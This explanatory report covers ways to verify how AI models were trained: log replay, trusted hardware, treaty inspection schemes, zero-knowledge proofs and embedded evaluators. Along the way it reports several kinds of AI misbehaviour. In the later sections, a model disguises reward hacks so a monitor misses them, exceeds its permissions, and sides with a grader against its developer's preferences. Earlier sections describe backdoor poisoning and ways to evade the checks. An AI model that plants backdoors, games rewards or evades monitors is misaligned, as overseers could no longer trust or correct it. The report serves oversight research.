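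Another of their experiments suggests that a few batches can be enough to plant a backdoor. They took a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at three points in its 143,000-step training schedule and trained it on batches made up entirely of poisoned passages, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Four batches were enough for a high success rate at all three points. In one case, they used five poisoned batches near the end of the schedule and then completed it with clean text. The backdoor weakened but still worked some of the time, and the model's scores on standard tests barely changed.

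Five false updates would escape 1% checking about 95% of the time. At 1,024 passages per batch, this attack used about 5,000 poisoned passages, far more than 250. Inserting that many would be very hard for an outsider, but not for a trainer who controls the batches. To catch five false updates with 95% confidence, the program would have to replay about 45% of the run.

The backdoors in these experiments were simple, and in Souly and colleagues' tests, later fine-tuning removed the ones planted in pretraining. A dishonest trainer could plant one during fine-tuning instead. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

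As with Open-1B, replay cannot expose poisoned documents that an honest trainer collected from the web and declared. But once someone identifies such a document, searching the log can show which updates used it.

### Restarting until the checks miss

A trainer who could secretly restart a run would get another chance each time a check exposed a false update. Liu and Sharma therefore require the trainer to register each run, and they treat an abandoned run as a failed one. They estimate that evading the checks by restarting would take about 100 full training runs on average. The estimate is right for a trainer with about 460 false updates, but a trainer with five would usually pass on the first attempt.

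The rule on abandoned runs would be hard to apply to production training, where faults force frequent restarts. A practical log would have to let the trainer return to an earlier checkpoint after a genuine failure. A dishonest trainer who saw the program select a false update for checking could then pretend that a machine had crashed and repeat the update honestly. To prevent this, the verifier would need to receive the first attempt's entry before the trainer learned of the selection, and the log would have to keep that entry.

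### The program that signs the log

The verifier relies on signed entries as evidence that the replays took place and matched, because it does not see the replays itself. The program that signs the entries runs on the trainer's computer. If the trainer could extract the signing key, it could write a false log in which every check passes.

Liu and Sharma assume in their mathematical proof that the signing program runs under a zero-knowledge system, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. To save time, their working version instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides a key inside deliberately obscure code. They assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate this code without breaking the log.

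The record of white-box cryptography gives little reason for confidence in that assumption. In contests held in 2017 and 2019, designers submitted programs that hid keys for AES, a standard encryption method. Attackers extracted the keys from every entry in a few days to several weeks, according to *On the Security Goals of White-Box Cryptography* (2020). Liu and Sharma's program does a different job, but the trainer, like those attackers, can analyze the code on its own machine.

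Parts of the logging program also share a Python session with the trainer's code. The program repeatedly checks whether anyone has altered its functions, but Liu and Sharma describe this protection as best-effort. They asked an AI coding agent running the Kimi K3 model to produce a false log that would pass, rather than commissioning a professional security audit. The agent had not succeeded after eight hours. That is encouraging, but the test was short compared with the contests, and a company with a valuable model to protect could spend months trying.

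Sending entries to the verifier as the program writes them offers some protection, because a trainer who extracts a key later cannot change entries already sent. A trainer with the key could still show different logs to different verifiers. Operators of other append-only logs guard against this with independent parties, also called witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that these witnesses check that entries have only been added to a log, then countersign its current state.

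### Trusted hardware in place of hidden code

Some processors can protect a signing program better than hidden code can. They have a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that keeps a program and its data separate from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The chip can sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. A verifier can then check that the intended program signed the log, as long as the chip is secure.

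*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, an early demonstration built by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, and the startup Mithril Security. It uses a simpler device, a security component found in most servers called the Trusted Platform Module. The module records hashes of the software as the computer starts, then ties the code and data used for fine-tuning to the resulting weights. AICert does not repeat any training updates.

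Aguirre and Millet overstate what this record can show when they write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They acknowledge that they had not addressed poisoned data. No third party had audited the system, and it did not cover training from scratch.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines trusted hardware with replay. Its system, AFTUNE, is for clients who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. The company trains on ordinary GPUs and sends the client hashes of intermediate results. After training, the client chooses which blocks of the computation to check, and a trusted environment on one of the company's processors recomputes them. Each block covers only a few layers over a few training steps, so the trusted environment never needs to hold the whole model.

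For a 14-billion-parameter model and blocks of four layers by eight steps, AFTUNE made training 17% slower, and checking one block took 77.5 seconds. The company also had to store 206 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, or about 100 terabytes for a million. The processor and the GPUs round differently, so the check allows a small tolerance. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, successful attacks on the weights required changes far larger than these rounding differences.

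AFTUNE has the same weakness against concentrated changes. Jin and colleagues note that an attacker's best strategy is to alter as few blocks as possible. The client can improve its chances by checking the first layers, where altered text enters the model. In an example with an 8-billion-parameter model and a tenth of the training data poisoned, checking a random 20% of all blocks gave a 36% chance of detection. Checking half as many blocks, all in the first layers, raised the chance to 98%. But five poisoned steps in a row could fit inside a single eight-step block, and a client who checked 10% of the first-layer blocks would have a 10% chance of finding that block. To be certain of detecting a change, the client would have to check every block in which it could appear.

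*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) is closer in design to Training Witnesses. It concerns differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. A trusted environment on an ordinary processor holds the model's state, applies the updates and keeps the record, while an untrusted GPU computes the gradients. The trusted environment recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work.

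Running all of training inside trusted hardware would remove the need for sampling, because the attestation would cover the program that performed every update. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) found that this made steps on four GPUs take 8.68 times as long on average, mainly because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent to one another. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a slowdown of 10% to 13% for models of about 40 billion parameters on eight newer B200 GPUs. Training in an 8-bit format took 24% longer.

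Those figures suggest that complete coverage could slow training less than Liu and Sharma's 1% checks, although the models and machines were different. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. They did not test its security, and they used only one server, whereas large runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers. The protected mode also blocks the fast direct transfers that such runs normally use between machines.

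Trusted hardware is also less secure when its owner is the suspect. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports on TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the latest protections from all three main chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers used this attack to forge an Intel attestation that passed at the highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope for their products. This may be acceptable to a client worried about a rogue employee at a cloud company, but a verifier checking a developer that owns its data centre would also need seals, cameras or inspections.

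### Runs that were never logged

Even a complete and accurate log covers only the run that produced it. Liu and Sharma exclude the starting weights from their guarantee, so a trainer could train a model on benchmark answers without a log, then start the logged run from that model. The verifier would therefore have to check where the starting weights came from, as in Proof-of-Learning.

Parallel runs are harder to discover. A trainer could try several seeds on other machines, then repeat its preferred run and log only the repeat. With deterministic software and the same setup, the repeat would produce the same model, and the log would contain no sign of the other runs. A trainer could also use an unlogged model to write the training text for the logged one. The log would identify the text but not the computation or data used to produce it.

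Trainers may have ordinary commercial reasons for such omissions. Aguirre and Millet warn that competition gives developers many incentives to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made.

A wider reporting duty could cover some of these runs. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers report every AI system during and after training and commit all its checkpoints to at least one independent body. To enforce that duty, the body would need a way to find unreported training, such as accounting for the chips that could have run it.

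## Proposals for checking training between rival states

In 2023, Shavit designed a system for tracking AI chips and checking what they had trained, for use by governments that regulate companies and by states that have signed a treaty. Checking is hardest between rival states, because the verifier cannot rely on the trainer's staff, chips or logs, and the trainer fears that inspectors will steal its models and data. However, a state that wants to stay in the treaty will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, which helps the verifier. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary.

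### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

In Shavit's system, firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) interrupts each AI chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. The firmware also hashes the copy and either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The weights depend on everything that happened earlier in the run, so the copy can serve as a fingerprint of that run.

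An inspector who finds a hash asks the trainer for the matching training transcript, which contains the run's data, settings and checkpoints. To protect its secrets, the trainer at first provides only hashes of these files. It later loads the files themselves into a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips with no outside connection that both sides trust. The cluster replays segments of the run, much as in Proof-of-Learning, and checks whether the run obeyed the treaty.

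Inspectors need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a treaty limits each run to D chip-days of computing, and a trainer with C chips carries out a run at least twice that size. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance of saving at least one in 30 days. To have a 90% chance of finding evidence of the run within 30 days of its end, Shavit's formula requires roughly

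885 × C / D

inspections a year. For 100,000 chips and a limit of 115,000 chip-days, that is about 770. If the limit were 3,640 chip-days, roughly what OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 would need on H100s, it would be about 24,300. Small runs are harder to find because they leave traces on fewer chips or for less time.

Shavit also considered a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Enforcing a limit of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

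These numbers assume that the verifier can recognise a false transcript, which Shavit leaves as an open problem. A state might use more computing power to forge a transcript than the real run took. Many chips already sold lack the security features that the firmware needs, and a state may suspect its rival's chipmaker of leaving a way to turn off the logging. The two sides would also have to agree on chips for the trusted cluster.

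### Network taps and a secured room

MIRI's 2026 overview, a working draft by Cankaya, describes a design meant to work without chips that both sides trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build such chips and succeeded only with extremely simple ones. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, and simple optical parts control what passes between them. A fibre splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

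The system records the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers:

1. A network tap, a small device on the cable, copies the traffic and hashes it in batches.
2. The hashes leave the building on a fibre that both sides can read. The operator of the data centre computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it, and writes a list of what each batch contained.
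4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching traffic into a secured room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three separate computer systems in the room check the traffic against the hashes and repeat the computation. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
6. The room releases a result only if the systems agree. By default, the result reveals nothing except which hashes passed.

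Repeating the computation takes powerful chips, which are too complex for a state to secure fully. Each system therefore has a simple control device that sends the inputs to a fast machine and compares the machine's result with the one the operator claimed. The control device withholds the claimed result from the fast machine, so a compromised machine cannot simply return it.

Cankaya's tap builds on *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a gateway with several processors that check one another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) had already sketched a protocol based on taps, but noted that taps on individual chips would be very difficult to install and that taps further from the chips would capture less.

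This trade-off matters more for training than for inference (running finished models). A few hundred chips can answer users' requests as a self-contained unit, so a tap at the unit's edge captures the prompts and answers. In training, gradients travel between machines throughout the cluster, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap its much faster internal network, probably by sampling a few links at a time.

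Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be installable within weeks or months. Nobody has built the complete system, and the draft lists basic open questions, such as what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre. The system does not cover data centres that the verifier does not know about, so a treaty would still need something like Shavit's register of chips.

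### The dispute over exact replay

Replay in the secured room has to match the original exactly. Otherwise, the three systems might give different results for an honest computation, and small unexplained differences in the traffic could carry hidden information. Cankaya expects exact results if operators avoid atomic additions and record the few settings that determine rounding.

A reader who replied to the draft thought this greatly understated the work. Exact replay requires every part of the software stack to be deterministic, including the framework, the mathematical and communication libraries, the compiler, every custom kernel and the data pipeline. Much of the code belongs to vendors who do not publish it, and any update can break exactness without warning, so operators would have to freeze their software or test it again after every change. The burden would fall equally on permitted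 and forbidden work, and the reader predicted that it would drive both to machines outside the system.

Cankaya answered that inference, at least, is already normally deterministic when the hardware and software stay fixed. Cankaya cited the emulator experiments and DeepSeek's kernels, which the company says cause minimal slowdown, and also argued that developers already have an incentive to make their software deterministic. The reader conceded the point about inference.

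Cankaya and the reader agreed that training is harder to check than inference. Cankaya suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready. A verifier can replay a segment of training if the trainer has kept the checkpoint before it. The reader therefore overstated the difficulty in saying that random samples can't be checked with little compute because training steps depend on accumulated state.

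Tests suggest that making training deterministic slows it by an amount that depends on the setup. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), made the training of a 7-billion-parameter model deterministic on eight H100s. Steps took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. But they did not split individual matrix multiplications among GPUs, as developers often do with larger models. For the large messages that GPUs exchange when multiplications are split, the only deterministic settings of NVIDIA's communication library cut bandwidth by 64% or 89%. The researchers estimate that the faster setting could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, although the delay might shrink if the GPUs communicate while they compute.

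The objection about updates also has merit, since ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs thousands of times in three months to change code or data. The trainer would not have to freeze its software, because a verifier could archive each version and replay a step with the version in use at the time. But someone would still have to check that each new version was deterministic. Whether work would move elsewhere depends less on the software than on how many of the world's chips the treaty covers.

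### What a mismatch means

Even if replay is normally exact, a verifier cannot tell from a failed check alone what caused the failure. The trainer may have cheated, a chip may have made an error, or the verifier's software may have mishandled an unusual case. MIRI's overview calls this the attribution problem.

It matters because the system relies on deterrence. If p is the chance of detection, L the loss that a state would suffer if caught, and G its gain from cheating, cheating does not pay when

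pL > G.

But the state suffers the loss only if the verifier concludes that it cheated. If the verifier reaches that conclusion in a fraction q of the cases it detects, the condition for deterrence becomes pqL > G. Suppose the loss L is five times the gain G, and the chance of detection p is 90%. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the expected loss is 4.5 times the gain. If it dismisses nine out of ten mismatches as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to 0.45 times the gain, which is too small to deter cheating.

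Treating every mismatch as cheating would also wreck the agreement, because honest runs produce mismatches too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one silent hardware error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run the size of Llama 3's largest, at roughly ten million GPU-hours, would have 100 to 1,000 such errors. If each one corrupted a different step of a 1.2-million-step run and stayed in the record, 3,000 random replays would hit between 0.25 and 2.5 corrupted steps on average. The same number of replays would find about three mismatches if a trainer had falsified one step in a thousand. At the higher error rate, a verifier could not reliably distinguish that trainer from an honest one by counting mismatches.

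Under Cankaya's draft, an operator who cannot produce traffic that matches a hash fails outright. If the traffic matches but the replay gives a different result, or if the systems in the secured room give conflicting results, the two sides investigate. Before the treaty takes effect, they would test the equipment to learn which false alarms are common, and agree on a procedure that reveals more information at each stage until they can tell whether the cause was a technical fault or deliberate cheating. The draft cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs.

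It does not specify that procedure, partly because Cankaya considers it a political matter. The reader who had raised the problem of software updates objected that the false-alarm rate is a technical property of the detector and limits what any later investigation can establish. The rate could be especially high for the draft's "inspector agents", AI programs that would read recorded work and judge whether it broke the rules. A second reader feared that these agents would raise so many false alarms that verifiers would learn to ignore them.

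Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose statistical tests to distinguish hardware faults from deliberate changes. Faults tend to follow known patterns, such as those caused by overheating or a failing row of memory, while deliberate changes would probably look more structured. To design such tests, researchers first need to measure how often current chips fail and in what ways. Even then, the tests would yield probabilities, and a state accused on that basis could still blame its hardware.

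### A proof in place of the secured room

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the verifier's computers to handle the trainer's secrets. This cryptographic method lets one party show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, which here would be the weights, the data and the model's design. Cankaya's draft treats such proofs as a possible replacement for the secured room once they become efficient enough.

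Random sampling already makes the computation needed to check inference look manageable. Proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one GPU. By the draft's estimate, 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of its example fleet of 200,000, could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests were false.

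Training is harder to prove because it also includes the backward pass and the update. Arithmetic is also a problem because proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, with no rounding. Earlier systems therefore converted the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale, and proved a slightly different computation from the one the chip had performed. This may be acceptable for a single answer, but in training the differences would accumulate, and the proved computation would produce different weights from the chip's.

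Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove the floating-point computation itself. Before training, the trainer publishes

h = H( H(specification), R(data), R(W₀) ),

where H is a hash function, R gives the root of a Merkle tree and W₀ is the set of starting weights. The specification, which stays private, describes every operation in a training step, including the order of addition. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six intermediate results in each layer, and a tap or a secure network card hashes the traffic between machines.

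The auditor can then challenge a step. The trainer repeats that step on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate results into a public checking program. The program checks that these results match the published roots and the recorded traffic, and that a random sample of the outputs follows from the inputs. It runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves it ran the program correctly.

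To check floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, the program splits each number into its sign, exponent and significant digits. In bfloat16, for example, 6.5 is 208 × 2⁻⁵ and 3 is 192 × 2⁻⁶. The program multiplies 208 by 192 and adds the exponents to get 39,936 × 2⁻¹¹, or 19.5. It then checks that the chip added this product to the running total and rounded correctly. Each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the small equations from which a proof is built.

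One output of a large matrix multiplication can be the sum of 16,384 products, so checking it takes about 1.5 million constraints. Checking every output would take far too much computation, so the auditor checks 4,605 chosen at random. If an error affects at least 1% of all the outputs, the auditor has at most about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing it. The chance is higher for errors that affect fewer outputs.

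The protocol has three kinds of proof. The first covers an initial training step on data the auditor chooses, to show that the published specification describes a program that runs. The second covers steps the auditor selects during the run. The third enforces a limit the trainer declared in advance, such as a maximum number of operations. Each step's proof adds that step's operations to a running total and fails if the total exceeds the limit.

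Limits on computing may need few checks. If a trainer used α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the training batches would reveal this with probability

1 − α^(−Q).

Seven checks would expose a doubling with 99% probability. The tap also counts the training steps independently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit, which would cover only the declared run, would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

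### The estimates behind 36 months

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or by mid-2029. They expect special-purpose chips for verification to take six to ten years. For a $100 million run of a model like Llama 3's largest, they estimate these costs:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
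| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an improved program |
| Proofs for a mixed set of challenges | 0.33% | Projected |
| Storing weights from the last 100 steps | Less than 0.1% | Projected |

The total of about 2% to 10% is low mainly because the trainer would prove so little of the run. The mixed set includes 10,000 checks of single operations but only ten proofs of complete steps. Proving one complete step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the cost of the training.

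Even $14,000 may be too low. The calculation assumes 2,048 tokens per step, while Llama 3's steps used up to 16 million. Each weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so proving the update for a whole batch would take more work unless the auditor also sampled within the batch. The 81-terabyte storage estimate includes only the weights, but checking an update also requires AdamW's running averages.

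The figure of 90 constraints is an estimate too, with a stated range of 50 to 150. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of a simpler kind of model, avoids floating point because earlier work needed hundreds to thousands of constraints for each such addition or multiplication. The estimate also assumes the chip rounds after every addition. Badash and colleagues found that an H100 adds sixteen products at once, so the checking program would need different rules to reproduce that chip's arithmetic.

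Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge the need for chip-specific rules in their list of thirteen open problems:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | 1. Find a faster way to check floating-point matrix multiplication<br>2. Reduce the constraints per operation<br>3. Prove the backward pass of a language model in floating point |
| Determinism | 4. Make the backward pass of attention deterministic with less than 5% overhead<br>5. Describe the arithmetic of each type of chip |
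| Trusted observations | 6. Build an open tap that can keep up with the network<br>7. Match network traffic to the numbers in the model<br>8. Observe traffic between GPUs inside a machine<br>9. Distinguish hardware faults from cheating |
| Other kinds of training | 10. Cover mixture-of-experts models<br>11. Cover reinforcement learning<br>12. Cover runs spread over several data centres |
| Tools | 13. Convert ordinary training code into the specification |

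They consider the third problem the riskiest. They want either a working proof for a model with at least a million parameters, with gradients that exactly match the GPU's, or a clear reason it cannot be done. A fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. Problems 10 and 11 also limit which developers the method could cover. DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, and a claim about which behaviour a developer rewarded concerns reinforcement learning.

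### Measured costs of proving training

Existing systems have proved complete training steps, though only in fixed-point arithmetic and mostly for small networks. *zkDL* (2023) was an early system for neural networks, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the reported overheads of two other systems, Kaizen and ZKAudit.

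| System | Model | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Image network, 3.5 million parameters | 328 s |
| Kaizen | Image network, 10.1 million parameters | 882 s |
| *zkDL* | Eight-layer network, 10 million parameters | Less than 1 s |
| *VeriLoRA* | Language model, 13 billion parameters, mostly frozen | About 250 s |

The large gap between Kaizen and zkDL shows how much the overhead of such proofs depends on the network and the proof method, so a single figure means little. At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years for a network 40,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model. VeriLoRA's figure, from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, is more encouraging, since proving 1,000 steps of fine-tuning would take about three days on one A100. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls this kind of fine-tuning the natural starting point, since most of the model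 stays fixed, and notes that the proofs of individual steps can be combined into one certificate for the whole run.

Liang and colleagues consider proving the full training of a large language model impractical because it would take too much computation. In their system, the trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. The trainer then proves how well the model predicts those texts without revealing the weights. By adding up measurements of separate operations, they estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens would take 131 seconds. The proving time does not depend on the length of the training run, because the proof contains no information about how the model was trained. A state could use the system to show that a model passes an agreed test, but not that the state kept a promise about training data, rewards or computing.

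## Outside evaluators and regulators who read a company's training records

Outsiders who examine how companies train commercial AI models read the developer's records and talk to its staff, but do not replay any of the training. Until recently, most only tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of such tests. A model can cause harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently during them.

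Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. It wants to place its staff inside AI companies as embedded evaluators, who would examine a model's development as it happens.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed embedded evaluators to verify the slowdown. Amodei promised the evaluators about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Other leading companies also committed to "employee-like access" to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

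Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a first trial in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will have "scoped rules of access", which may let them see less than an employee would. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers of the findings should be able to learn if OpenAI refused to show the team part of a training run.

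Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Someone would notice subversive reasoning if it occurred.

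Subversion here means a model's attempt to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. The claim about incentives is about how the model was trained, so an evaluator can test it only with evidence from the training run.

### From a claim about incentives to evidence

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the program generates a group of answers to the same task and compares their scores. If R_i is the score of answer i and the group has G answers, the program computes

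A_i = R_i − (R₁ + … + R_G)/G.

The update makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of eight answers passes a test by switching off a monitor, two pass honestly, and the other five fail. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.375 and the subversive answer gets A_i = 0.625, which means training has rewarded subversion. If all eight answers had passed, A_i would have been zero for each, and the subversive answer would have had no effect despite getting the same score.

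An evaluator who sees only a subversive answer and its score cannot tell whether training encouraged it. The evaluator also needs the whole group of answers, the scoring rule and how the program turns scores into updates. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) adds that an evaluator should know whether the developer gives bad answers a low score or removes them from the data. A low score discourages subversion, whereas removing the answer only avoids rewarding it.

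Outside readers can start with the environments, which are the tasks, tools and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two checks the company made before training. The first looked for tasks the model could pass by cheating and for scoring rules that did not match the instructions. The second looked for tasks where gaining power or resources would improve the model's score. No environment rated highly on the second check, and staff found nothing of concern when they reviewed those with the highest ratings. The first check led to many repairs, but Anthropic has not measured its effectiveness and knows that it missed some faulty environments.

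Transcripts show what the model did in those environments. If an evaluator reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random and finds no subversion, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the run's transcripts contain subversion that a reader would recognise. A run with ten million transcripts could still have almost 10,000 that do.

An AI monitor can read far more transcripts than people can, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic tested its monitor on examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough for staff to treat them as a severe issue. It was unreliable when the model did only the graded part of a task or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

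Anthropic then took hacks that the monitor reliably detected and asked Mythos Preview to disguise them. No hack fell below the threshold for a severe issue after a single rewrite. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of them below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. An evaluator would want to check the training code to confirm that it doesn't, since the value of the transcript search depends on it.

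Checkpoints can reveal a tendency that later training has hidden. Apollo suspects that signs of scheming may appear partway through post-training and disappear before the final checkpoint. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment by Apollo on checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint sided with what it believed the grader wanted, against the developer's preferences, 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. This kind of test requires the developer to have kept the checkpoints, but it does not need exact arithmetic, because the evaluator studies the saved model without repeating the steps that produced it.

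The evaluator also needs a history of the changes made during training. Apollo proposes that developers record what they observed before each change and how they responded. For example, if a model's reasoning contains a disturbing passage, the developer might add examples of more pleasant reasoning to the training data. One such change may be reasonable, but after many rounds the developer has in effect selected a model whose reasoning looks good, even though each dataset may appear harmless on its own. Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this selection pressure is acceptable.

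Anthropic's report describes one such change. After staff saw Mythos Preview exceed its permissions during early internal use, the company added training environments that penalised this behaviour. It made the environments different from its tests and did not check progress on those tests while developing them, so that better results would be less likely to reflect practice on similar tasks. An evaluator would need earlier versions of the environments and a record of when staff ran each test to verify this account.

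Documents alone are hard to interpret. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, and that they mainly need access to people. Staff can explain why a dataset changed, which rule they thought they were following and which record would answer a question. Their memories are weaker evidence than a log written at the time, but auditors can learn from an interview that a log is missing.

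Even complete evidence for the claim about incentives would not establish that the model is safe. Anthropic distinguishes misbehaviour that training rewarded directly from several kinds that might leave no sign in post-training data. A model could retain bad behaviour from pretraining, or learn something harmful from examples that each look harmless. This is partly why Apollo's other three claims are needed.

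### Training that broke the developer's own rule

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it can help developers notice bad intentions. But if the reward code has access to this reasoning and penalizes suspicious passages, the model may learn to leave those passages out and misbehave anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from the reward code, but both have reported failing to do so.

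*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes three cases of such training. With Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, the cause seems to have been confusion within Anthropic about whether it wanted to avoid this training at all. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped to clear up the confusion. Nobody could have identified a violation by searching the training code until someone had established what the rule was.

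The second case was a technical error that exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed it in the report published with the model. In April 2026, the company disclosed a much larger error that affected about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview. This error occurred only in operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so when Anthropic reported the small error in Opus 4.6, it had not yet disclosed a far larger one in the same model.

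OpenAI found its own cases of accidental chain-of-thought grading by building a program to detect it and running that program on records of past runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the grading affected 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task) for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI could do this search because it still had usable records, but the search came after training, too late to keep the affected updates out of those models.

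Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error. The formula for random replays confirms this, and gives the chances for the other two errors:

| Share of samples exposed | Chance that 100 random samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

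These figures assume that the inspector knows reasoning text should not be there. They also assume that the sample covers the whole run. An inspector who looked only at programming tasks would have missed the 8% error, because it occurred only in other kinds of task.

Redwood also suggests an automatic test in which a program changes only the reasoning in a logged transcript and runs the reward code again. If the score changes by more than the usual random variation, the reward code probably has access to the reasoning. The test replays one small part of the training process and needs neither the model's weights nor a large cluster. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

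### Measuring the effect on the model

It is easier to tell from training records how many episodes broke the rule than what the model learned from those episodes. Anthropic does not know whether the 8% error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. To investigate the effect, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no clear difference in their scores. It also measured how well the models' reasoning revealed their behaviour, and found that this stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training.

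OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, and the measure did not change. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company repeated the training to see whether a fault had affected the model's behaviour, so the new weights did not have to match the old ones. Like the repeated runs that Chang and colleagues studied, such a comparison can reveal a large average effect but may miss a rare one.

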